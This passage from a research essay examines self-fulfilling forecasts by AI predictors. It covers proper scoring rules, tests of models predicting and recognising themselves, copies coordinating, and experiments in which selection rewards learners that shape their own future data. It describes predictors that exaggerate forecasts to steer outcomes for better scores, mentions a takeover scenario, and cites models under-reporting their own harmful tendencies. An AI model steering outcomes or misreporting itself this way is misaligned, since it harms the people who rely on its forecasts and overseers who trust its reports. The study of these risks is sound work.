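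Evan Hubinger objected to dualism for another reason. He argued that training favours simple models, and that a predictor that also represents itself would contain two descriptions of the same prediction process. Using one set of machinery for both would be simpler, so the model would come to identify itself with the thing it represents. John_Maxwell disagreed, and the two didn't resolve the question. He answered that ordinary training data aren't about the model, so it has no second description to merge. He added that a model could detect that two things behave alike without treating them as the same thing, just as an office can contain two identical staplers.

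The claim that training data aren't about the model is weaker for language models in 2026, because the web contains a great deal of text about them. The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that such text can affect how a model acts. This effect doesn't show that a model can recognise a particular forecast as its own, but researchers can test that directly.

A model may also reach a self-fulfilling forecast through a crude description of itself. One commenter imagined a predictor that believes "the box on the desk" always gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks the predictor how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. It reasons that the answer depends on how carefully they protect the records, which depends on what the box tells them. If the box gives a low probability, they will give up on digital storage and buy more paper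 and paperclips. The predictor therefore gives the lowest self-fulfilling answer, which confirms its belief about the box, without having to simulate itself or recognise that it is the box.

### Is it enough to keep influenced outcomes out of training?

Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the case for dualism depends on how developers train the model. If it publishes forecasts and developers then adjust it according to what happened, versions that find fixed points will make smaller errors, and training may favour them. John_Maxwell said he meant a model fitted to a fixed set of data. Finnveden accepted that such a model, if developers froze it after training, probably wouldn't look for fixed points.

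A simple precaution is never to train on an outcome if anybody saw the model's forecast before the outcome was known. Counterfactual oracles, which developers score only when nobody sees the answer, use this idea. Its supporters argue that training then cannot reward a self-fulfilling forecast.

Critics reply that a very capable model could deduce that self-fulfilling forecasts exist, even if its training data contained no examples. In one critic's scenario, a model that has to complete a text considers the possibility that a hostile AI has filled the solar system with completions designed to corrupt the model. Those completions would be by far the most common, so the model outputs one, is corrupted by it, and brings about the takeover it had predicted. A supporter of the precaution found this far-fetched and was more worried about AI agents.

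*some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives a more general reason for concern. A consequentialist system, which chooses its outputs for their effects, can cope with a wider range of situations than a collection of heuristics, so it might also fit the past data best. The objection is that developers fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate, rather than starting with such an agent and asking it to predict. The argument from generality shows that a consequentialist could fit the data, but not that training would find one before finding something simpler.

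The precaution avoids training the model to prefer some fixed points over others, but that is only part of the problem. Suppose a capable model can correctly predict that printing 5 per cent would make the chance 8.5 per cent, and the newspaper asks it for the actual chance after publication. An accurate answer has to account for the effect of printing, however carefully the developers chose the training data.

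Training on outcomes that the forecasts did affect doesn't always create such a preference either. *Predictors as Agents* originally claimed that a predictor trained this way would choose the fixed point where it scored best, but its author later withdrew the claim. Suppose a model predicts A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, and whichever it predicts comes true. As with the closed groups of articles, the outcomes then match the model's own proportions, so training creates no pressure towards B even if B is easier to predict in detail. The author still expected the model's learning biases to give simpler fixed points more weight.

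The withdrawn claim fails because ordinary gradient training, unlike other kinds of training, treats the observed outcome as fixed when it calculates how to adjust the model.

### How training regimes differ

| Training regime | Can the model's forecasts affect the outcomes used to score it? | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on fixed text | No, although earlier models may have influenced the text | Accurate prediction of existing text, whether or not the model would count its influence |
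| Reinforcement learning on resolved questions | No | Accurate forecasts of settled events |
| Learning from live outcomes | Yes, if people or other systems see the forecasts | Under reinforcement learning, also forecasts that make themselves come true |
| Selection among checkpoints or populations | Only if the scores come from situations that the candidates influenced | Then, also candidates whose outputs made their task easier |

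Recent work on training language models to forecast mostly uses questions that have already resolved. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model could search the web, but filters restricted it to information published before each question's cutoff date. They based the reward on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent, and the model's error on 265 test questions was 0.254, slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) makes its training questions from daily news, and *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a comparison model on 52,183 news questions that resolved between August 2025 and February 2026.

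This kind of training improves forecasting but includes no examples of the model's own influence, so it does not resolve the underspecification. It may still make the model better at predicting how people would react to a forecast.

The same methods could work on live questions with very few changes. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model makes four separate forecasts of each event. Once the outcome is known, each forecast receives a logarithmic score, and training reinforces those that beat the group's average. If nobody sees the forecasts, they can't affect the outcome.

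But suppose the model drafts two forecasts of a run on the bank, 10 per cent and 90 per cent, and the newspaper prints one of them. If it prints 90, the chance of a run is 90 per cent, so the expected score is −0.33 for the printed draft and −2.08 for the other. If it prints 10, the scores are reversed. Training will therefore tend to strengthen whichever draft the newspaper printed. Comparing the drafts with each other doesn't remove this effect, because printing moves the outcome towards only one of them.

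### Selection can reward what gradient training ignores

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used small simulations to test whether learning systems would exploit their influence on their own future data. In one simulation, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction is zero for both. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a prediction raises the model's expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round but makes the next round easier to predict.

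Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never sacrificed accuracy in the current round to make the next round's task easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. With large populations, the models often learned to make this trade. Both training methods used prediction error as the measure of performance.

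Their other test was a prisoner's dilemma that each learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current round's reward by half a point but raised the next round's by a full point. Only the current round's reward counted for the learners, so they should always have defected. Population-based training again led many to cooperate, even when it compared them after every round and so had no longer a time horizon than theirs.

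Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because a learner's moves are similar over time. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to receive a higher reward, and selection favours it. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed in three of five runs without any population, cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in those runs. A forecasting system could benefit in a similar way if its forecasts this month resemble the ones that shaped events last month.

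Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one gave up reward another benefited, reduced the behaviour to nearly the level without population-based training. But with ten learners and selection after every round, up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative. The remedy also didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but changed readers' interests more. Krueger and colleagues had built the simulation so that recommendations would change readers, and the extra change appeared only among models with an accuracy above 60 per cent. These experiments show that selection can reward influence in simple settings, but they involved no language models and no people reading forecasts.

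Language-model developers commonly select among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. If the candidates' predictions influence the outcomes they are scored on, this selection can favor models that make those outcomes more certain. The comparison model in *AlphaBet* avoids this problem because its developers chose the checkpoint using 1,000 questions about events in March 2026, which the candidates couldn't have affected. A newspaper that kept whichever version had the best published record would not avoid it. In the bank example, a version that always printed 10 or always printed 90 would have an expected score of −0.33, while one that always printed 60 would have −0.67. All three would be perfectly calibrated, but the newspaper would discard the one that printed 60 because it left the outcome most uncertain.

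### Taking one's own output as evidence

A model can also make mistakes about its own output even when nobody reacts to it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices will correctly predict that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then picks a box itself without knowing where the prize is, the same statistics imply that its choice must be right, although its true chance of being right is one half.

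Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize and $a$ the chosen box. An expert's choice is evidence about the location, so

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The model's choice isn't evidence, because the model doesn't know $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat it as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which means that something outside the usual process set the value of $a$:

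$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta).$$

Reporters who cover the bank are like the expert, because they have information that the newspaper's model lacks. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the bank is short of cash, and that reporters who have seen the accounts open their article by saying so 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 5 per cent when it is false. The chance that the bank is short of cash rises to 67 per cent if a reporter writes that opening, but stays at 10 per cent if the model generates it.

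This needn't be a problem when the model samples a whole article, because it will produce that opening as often as reporters do, and the rest of the article should follow from it. It becomes a problem if an editor then asks the model whether the bank is short of cash, and the model answers as though a reporter had written the opening.

A model could treat its output as an intervention, rather than as evidence about the bank's accounts, and still count the output's influence on depositors. The sentence adds no information about those accounts, but publishing it could cause a run.

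Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the model imitated an expert who usually chose the best one. The model settled on the wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs when it treated its past choices as evidence, but came to favour the best machine in all three runs when it treated them as interventions. Three runs only illustrate the difference, and Ortega and colleagues expect it to be small when later observations reveal most of what the expert knew. They also warn that if a model's output enters the training data, later training will reinforce the model's mistakes.

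The proposed remedy is to let the model act while an expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done at each step. Training then rewards the model for giving the expert's choice a high probability, whatever the model chose. An archive of newspaper articles can't supply this training because it doesn't show what reporters would have written after an opening that the model invented.

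## Can present language models predict themselves and the effects of their output?

Training does not determine whether a model will account for its own influence, but experiments can show whether it has the abilities it would need. To forecast the chance of a bank run after publication, the newspaper's model has to predict how depositors will react to what the newspaper prints. If other newspapers use copies of the same model, it also has to predict what those copies will output, which is easier for a model that can predict its own answers. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, on tasks other than forecasting.

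### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked language models about answers they hadn't given. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to continue the words "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

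Binder and colleagues tested whether language models could predict their own behaviour. At first the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on datasets outside this training rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

That improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o has special knowledge of itself, because the examples could have taught any model how GPT-4o tends to answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, using the same number of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per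 cent on GPT-4o. The swap matters because a gap in one direction could mean only that one model is better at this kind of task.

Binder and colleagues concluded that the models have "privileged access", meaning information about themselves that an outsider with the same data lacks. They suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why, even after training, the models couldn't predict properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. If the explanation is right, the newspaper's model might be able to predict a percentage it will print, but not a whole article.

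*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to the control because two models with different training data may differ in ways that make each one better at predicting itself, even if neither can observe its own workings. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 21 models that supports this objection. A model's explicit judgements about text agreed with the probabilities it assigned, but similarity between models was enough to explain the agreement. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, which needn't involve awareness of its own processing.

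Several later experiments found no advantage in self-prediction. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how their answers would change under different conditions. Training helped a great deal, but each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found that models predict their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predict other models'.

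In *Strangers to Themselves*, the broadest test, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the model's behaviour when it saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. Asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging what the other models said about themselves gave 0.35. Averaging removes noise, which may explain part of the last figure, but it can't explain why asking a model about AI agents in general gave a higher correlation than asking it about itself.

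Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better at identifying their own tendencies than smaller models. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that it reported less harmful behaviour than it did for AI agents in general.

These results conflict with Binder's less than they first appear to. Binder and colleagues asked trained models about small features of very short answers. When they tested predictions of whether Llama would give in to a user's pushback, which is closer to Blandfort and Pawar's subject, Llama's advantage disappeared. It predicted itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it with 76.5 per cent accuracy.

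Newer evidence also supports privileged access. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of this advantage might come from a model seeing its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also showed the advantage. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights, such as how much price should matter. The models' reports of these weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. Untrained models couldn't guess them. But the trained models may have learned a fact about their preferences without being able to observe themselves making a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)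 calls the overall evidence mixed.

The source of a model's knowledge about its own output matters little for forecasting. If a model knows how AI assistants generally would answer a question about the bank, it can make a reasonable guess at what a copy of itself will print. A model can also find an accurate forecast without predicting itself, by checking possible figures against what it knows about depositors.

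### Recognising and matching copies

A model that reads a forecast online may treat it differently if it can tell that the forecast is its own. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models could identify which of ten models wrote a text, and their accuracy was close to chance. When asked whether they had written the text themselves, most models rarely said yes. Their accuracy on this question was generally below 90 per cent, the score a model would get by always saying no if one text in ten were its own.

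Earlier studies were more positive. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found that the assistant version of Llama 3 8B could recognise its own text in several tasks, while the pretrained version did poorly. They also found a direction in the model's internal activity that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny having written a text. This fits Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that assistants are most confident when reading their own answers. So a model's internal state can contain information about whether it wrote a text, even when the model answers questions about authorship badly.

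Copies of a model can affect the accuracy of each other's forecasts without recognising one another. Suppose several newspapers each ask a copy of the same model for a forecast about the bank, and depositors react to the figure that most of the newspapers print. If 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each come true if most newspapers printed it, a copy's forecast is accurate only if the others choose the same figure.

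Experiments suggest that copies would often manage this. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others got a reward for matching another participant or differing from one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

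| Reward for | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models adjusted their choices to the task. The number 1 made up 5.8 per cent of their choices when any number would do, and 78.8 per cent when they had to match. But copies had trouble giving different answers. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93 per cent of the time even when rewarded for differing. Newspapers that averaged forecasts from several copies would therefore get less variety than from the same number of independent forecasts.

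Ballestero and colleagues found that knowing the other player was a copy changed what models wrote in their reasoning but had little effect on their choices on average. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), this knowledge helped some models in games where players had to match, but it could hurt in games where they had to differ, because two copies tend to try to differ in the same way. Binder's self-prediction training didn't clearly improve models' ability to coordinate with themselves.

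More reasoning doesn't seem to help. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on matching games and found that models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group. When they increased the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120B, it often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose whichever option came first in a randomly ordered list. If forecasters settle on a self-fulfilling forecast this way, what happens to the bank could depend on the order of the figures in a prompt.

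A copy might also treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They told each of nine models how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, and most of the change occurred by 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often treating the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100.

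In the boxes example of Ortega and colleagues, a model wrongly treated its own choice as evidence of where the prize was. A model's choice can be sound evidence of what its copies will choose, though, because copies do tend to choose alike. Using this inference, a model could pick the self-fulfilling forecast it preferred and expect its copies to pick it too. But the models in Kundu's experiment didn't check whether the similarity was real. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

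### Predicting how readers will react

Much of the evidence about readers comes from Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines and recorded how many people clicked on each. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compared using a language model to predict the winners by simulating a panel of ten readers with different personalities and by asking about one generic reader. Both methods produced the same number of scores for each headline. According to *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), the panel ranked the headlines less accurately. The comparison was exploratory because it included outcomes that researchers had already examined.

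Models also overestimate how strongly people react in some cases and underestimate it in others. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites one study in which simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting a headline, and another in which uncorrected model outputs recovered only 39 per cent of the effect in the Upworthy data. It also cites work in which simulated customers expressed half as much resistance as real people who decided not to buy. Training on behaviour seems to help. A fairly small model trained on click records predicted shoppers' next actions better than leading models that were only prompted.

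An error of this size could make a model miss most of the accurate forecasts in the bank example. Suppose the model correctly estimates that the chance of a run is 5 per cent without a forecast, but estimates the effect of printing any forecast at only 39 per cent of its true size. By its estimates, only a forecast of about 6.5 per cent would be accurate, so it would miss the forecasts of 60 and 90 per cent, which would come true if printed. If the newspaper printed 6.5 per cent, the chance of a run would actually be 8.8 per cent.

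Models can influence readers without being able to predict how. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes that effective persuasion by language models isn't evidence of an advanced ability to model other minds, because a persuader can rely on general strategies that work on most people. A forecast could likewise start a bank run even though the model that wrote it had not predicted the run.

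There is less evidence on whether AI forecasts influence human forecasters or prediction markets, but market prices clearly influence AI forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system that could see market prices had a Brier score of 0.075, against 0.096 for the prices alone (lower is better). If such systems trade on these markets or publish forecasts that traders read, their output will affect the prices they later take as input.

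*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes prediction markets on whether scientific findings would replicate, with human traders, AI traders or both. Mixed markets were the most accurate in one field, and human markets did best in others. But these accuracy comparisons don't show whether the AI traders changed anyone's mind. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns of self-fulfilling AI forecasts but doesn't measure them. A useful experiment would show an AI forecast to a random half of a group of forecasters and compare their later predictions with those of the other half.

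### Markets where the forecasts set the price

Some experiments do ask language models to forecast something that depends on their forecasts. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, had six copies of a model predict a price over 50 rounds and rewarded them for accuracy. In one market, higher forecasts raised the price. If $\bar p$ is the average forecast, the price was

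$$\tfrac{20}{21}(\bar p + 3)$$

plus a little noise. In the other market, higher forecasts lowered it:

$$\tfrac{20}{21}(123 - \bar p).$$

Both markets have a fixed point at 60, but forecasts equally far from it can have very different errors. If all six copies forecast 66, the price is about 65.7 in the first market, so they are almost right, and about 54.3 in the second, so they are off by nearly 12.

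When higher forecasts lowered the price, copies of GPT-4 reached 60 in 10 to 15 rounds and copies of GPT-3.5 took about 25, compared with about 10 for people in an earlier experiment. When higher forecasts raised the price, the GPT-4 copies settled slightly above 60, while the GPT-3.5 copies drifted far from 60. The GPT-4 copies didn't settle in either market if they had access to only one round of their own earlier reasoning.

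The models' written reasoning suggests that they reached this result by extrapolating from past prices. In a rising market, GPT-3.5 repeatedly predicted that the trend would continue. At the turning point, one copy lowered its forecast by 2.5 euros even though it wrote that it expected a further rise. Both models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran a similar experiment with 15 mostly newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Today's price was the average forecast of tomorrow's price plus 3, all divided by 1.05. Under this rule, forecasts can be correct if the price stays at 60 or if its gap above 60 grows by 5 per cent each round. For example, if everyone expects 70.5 tomorrow, today's price is 70, and if everyone keeps expecting the gap to grow at that rate, their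 forecasts stay correct until they reach the experiment's upper limit of 1,000. The models didn't know the exact rule, but they had enough information to calculate that the asset was worth 60.

Some models settled on a price of 60, and others produced bubbles in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Groups of different models were less predictable. The same group could be stable in one run and produce repeated bubbles in another, sometimes when only a minority of its members were prone to them. Advanced models that stayed near 60 among their own copies followed trends when other models in a mixed group did. This made them more accurate and better paid, but could also make prices more volatile.

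These markets show that groups of models can settle on different self-consistent outcomes. The models may have done so without reasoning about their own influence, since each forecaster controlled only a sixth of the average and could learn from past prices.

### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have given a language model a response function, asked it for a probability, and then used its answer as the forecast in that function. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tests related reasoning by giving models sets of statements that refer to each other in a circle, where exactly one assignment of true and false is consistent. Models tended to call these sets contradictory. A model that makes this mistake might also wrongly conclude that no accurate forecast exists whenever a forecast affects its own outcome.

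The simplest direct test would use the bank-run function $f$ of Oesterheld and colleagues. The experimenter would give the model the equation and ask it for the probability of a run. The experimenter would also tell the model that the newspaper will print its answer $p$, that the chance of a run will then be $f(p)$, and that the chance would be 5 per cent if nobody saw a forecast. The model's answer would depend on how it handles the effect of printing.

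| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 5% | The model ignored the effect of printing |
| 8.5% | It followed the effect for one step |
| 10%, 60% or 90% | It found a fixed point |
| About 97% | It maximised its expected logarithmic score, although the chance of a run would be about 94% |

An answer of 10 per cent would still be ambiguous, because a model that starts at 5 and repeatedly follows the effects of its answer also approaches 10. The experimenter could check by raising the chance when no forecast is made from 5 to 70 per cent and leaving $f$ unchanged. The fixed points would not change, but a model that follows the effects step by step would now approach 90.

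Another useful test would be to ask the model which forecast would come true if somebody else were making it. If the model solves this version but answers 5 per cent when the forecast is its own, it can do the mathematics but fails to apply it to itself. Testing it on functions with one fixed point or none would show whether it can tell these cases apart. Asking many copies of the model the original question would show whether they favour the same fixed point.

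The wording of the prompt also matters. Asking for "a forecast that will be accurate once printed" directs the model to look for a fixed point, while asking for "the probability of a run" leaves the question open to interpretation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests that a model trained only on historical data might begin to use its influence once it has learned that it has some, and the second wording is the better test of that. A more realistic version would leave out the function, describe the depositors in words, and publish each answer to a simulated crowd. A model that finds 10 per cent when given the equation may still print 5 per cent when given only a month of news about the bank.

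## Which forecast earns the best score, and can the scoring be changed?

A model that answered the bank-run question with about 97 per cent would probably be maximising its expected logarithmic score, even though the newspaper could print 10, 60 or 90 per cent and be exactly right. A proper scoring rule guarantees that honesty scores best, but only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If $S(p,q)$ is the expected score of forecast $p$ when outcomes follow $q$, the *performatively optimal* forecast maximises $S(p,f(p))$, and it is usually not a fixed point.

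### Why a small exaggeration pays

Suppose the newspaper plans to print 90 per cent, which would be accurate, but considers printing 91. If the chance of a run stayed at 90 per cent, printing 91 would lower the expected score from −0.3251 to −0.3257. This ordinary penalty for a dishonest forecast is tiny because the expected score is nearly flat around the honest report.

But printing 91 also raises the chance of a run to 90.6 per cent. That forecast scores −0.09 if there is a run and −2.41 if the month is calm, so even a small increase in the chance of a run improves the expected score a great deal. The expected score rises to −0.311, and the gain from influence is more than 20 times the penalty for dishonesty.

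For any forecast $p$, the slope of the expected logarithmic score is

$$\frac{f(p)-p}{p(1-p)} + f'(p)\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term measures the gain from moving the forecast towards the truth, and it is zero at a fixed point. The second measures the gain from moving the truth towards the outcome with the higher forecast probability. This second term equals 1.41 at 90 per cent, so the newspaper gains by printing a higher number. At 10 per cent it is −0.88, and the newspaper gains by printing a lower one. An honest forecast between 0 and 100 per cent can score best only if the second term is also zero, which requires either a forecast of exactly 50 per cent or readers who don't react to small changes in the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a version of this formula for every differentiable scoring rule and any number of outcomes.

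### The best forecast for the bank

The table gives expected logarithmic scores for the bank-run function.

| Printed forecast | Chance of a run after printing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | −0.252 |

The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent tie because the logarithmic score treats a probable run and a probable calm month alike. As before, the forecast of 60 per cent scores much worse because it leaves the outcome more uncertain.

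The best-scoring forecast overall is 97.3 per cent. A newspaper that maximised its score would therefore make a run likely and then overstate its probability. The forecast is 3.6 points too high, so it gives the bank a 2.7 per cent chance of avoiding a run, less than half the true chance of 6.3 per cent.

The score has a lower peak at a forecast of 5.5 per cent, where the newspaper would understate the risk. A predictor that started from a low forecast and made only small improvements would stop there. The higher peak is at a forecast that a run is likely, because of how these depositors react. The most alarming forecast leaves a 5.4 per cent chance of calm, while the most reassuring one leaves an 8.1 per cent chance of a run. If the depositors were calmer, the peak at the low forecast could be the higher one.

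Exaggeration also improves the expected score when the newspaper publishes a single sampled article. In the earlier example, a run follows a "run" article with probability 0.9 and a "calm" article with probability 0.2. If the model produces "run" with probability $r$, the chance of a run is $0.2 + 0.7r$. The self-consistent value of $r$ is two thirds, which gives an expected score of −0.637. But the best expected score, −0.448, comes when $r$ is about 0.96, which makes the true chance of a run 0.87.

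Readers of this newspaper would have trouble noticing anything wrong, because the published article would turn out right about 90 per cent of the time, slightly more often than under the self-consistent model. But the chance of a run would have risen from 67 to 87 per cent.

### How often honesty loses

A different proper scoring rule doesn't generally solve the problem, even when there is only one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, and any fixed point strictly between the extremes, there is a response function with only that fixed point for which some other forecast scores better. (A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best report when forecasts have no influence.)

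Their proof starts from a hypothetical case in which every forecast makes itself accurate. Even there, some forecasts earn higher expected scores than others, because strictly proper rules favour some outcome probabilities. The proof then shifts the outcome probability slightly towards one value. For example, with $f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p$, the only accurate forecast is 60 per cent, which has an expected score of −0.673 under the logarithmic rule. Printing 95 per cent makes the true probability 91.5 per cent and raises the expected score to −0.302. The newspaper therefore gains by exaggerating, even though the response function has a slope below 1 and so meets the condition of Banach's theorem.

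Their next theorem concerns how common such cases are. If we draw the response function at random from a broad family of smooth curves, then under mild conditions on that family, the probability is zero that any fixed point strictly between the extremes earns the best score. Such a point could earn it only if the second term of the slope were zero exactly where the curve crosses the diagonal, which almost never happens with a random smooth curve.

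The theorem doesn't cover responses with flat stretches, which rules and thresholds can produce. For example, if the chance of a run is 40 per cent after every forecast below 50, and 20 per cent after every other forecast, the honest forecast of 40 per cent scores best. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error, which may be negligible if few people read the newspaper.

### How large the error can be

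Oesterheld and colleagues bound the error of the best-scoring forecast by

$$\|p-f(p)\| \le \frac{\|Df(p)\|\,\|g(p)\|}{\gamma_p}.$$

The left side is the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. On the right, $\|Df(p)\|$ measures how strongly the true probabilities respond to a small change in the forecast, $\|g(p)\|$ measures how much the score of forecast $p$ changes as the true probabilities shift, and the denominator $\gamma_p$ measures how sharply the scoring rule penalises misreports near $p$. This distance must therefore be small if readers hardly react to the forecast, or if the penalty for inaccuracy is large compared with the gain from shifting the outcome.

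For a single probability, the logarithmic rule limits the error to about 22 percentage points times the steepest slope of $f$. The quadratic rule, which is equivalent to the Brier score, limits it to 50 points times that slope.

With $f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2p$, the only accurate forecast is 87.5 per cent. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 100 per cent scores best, although the true chance is then 90 per cent, so the error reaches the limit of 10 points. Under the logarithmic rule, the best forecast is about 92 per cent, when the true chance is about 88 per cent. Certainty about an uncertain event never scores best under this rule, because a forecast of 100 per cent scores minus infinity if the event does not happen.

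A forecast with a small error can still be far from a fixed point. If $f$ shrinks differences by a factor $L$ below 1, the distance to the fixed point is at most the error divided by $1-L$, and for a given error this bound grows without limit as $L$ approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a response function that equals $0.024 + 0.97p$ for forecasts up to 80 per cent and stays at 80 per cent above that. The only fixed point is 80 per cent, but the best forecast under the logarithmic rule is about 0.5 per cent, which makes the true chance 2.8 per cent. That forecast is nearly accurate, and in this case the depositors benefit when the newspaper tries to maximise its score.

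Oesterheld and colleagues ran two sets of simulations to see how large these errors typically are. The first used two outcomes and straight-line response functions with slopes from 0 to 1. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest errors they found matched the theoretical limits. The errors shrank for steeper slopes, because almost any forecast comes close to fulfilling itself when the slope is near 1.

The second set of runs used five outcomes, the quadratic rule and 1,000 random linear response functions, and 948 runs finished within the time limit. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities, which is about the error from putting one probability 7 percentage points too high and another 7 too low. The middle half of the errors lay between 0.042 and 0.138. The best-scoring forecast was farther from the fixed point, at 0.152 on average. Errors tended to be larger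 when the fixed point was lopsided, and this mattered somewhat more than how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome.

These linear functions have the same form as the response to a sampled document, so the simulations are relevant to text predictors as well as to printed percentages. But Oesterheld and colleagues drew the consequences of each outcome independently at random, as if a "run" article and a "rescue" article would lead to completely unrelated months. Most forecasts probably have less influence than that, so the averages are a poor guide to a real newspaper's errors.

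### Scoring rules designed to limit the error

With two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on the slope of $f$. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule. In terms of a single probability, it can take the form

$$S(p,x) = e^{Kp}\left(x - p + \tfrac{1}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. The error of the best forecast is then at most the steepest slope of $f$ divided by $K$. If the slope never exceeds 1, setting $K$ to 100 keeps the error within one percentage point.

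The drawback is that the rule penalises the same misreport much more heavily at some forecasts than at others. With $K = 100$, the penalty is about 17 million times as large near a forecast of 67 per cent as near 50 per cent. A model trained with this rule might learn to forecast well near 67 per cent but badly near 50. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

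Among accurate forecasts, the exponential rule also gives higher scores to higher ones. In the bank example with $K = 100$, the best forecast of a run is about 91.5 per cent, and the true chance is 90.9 per cent. If developers applied the same rule to the probability of a calm month, the best forecast of a run would be just below 10 per cent. Both versions produce nearly accurate forecasts, but the choice between them would determine whether the bank is likely to fail, so a developer who makes that choice deliberately is giving the predictor a goal.

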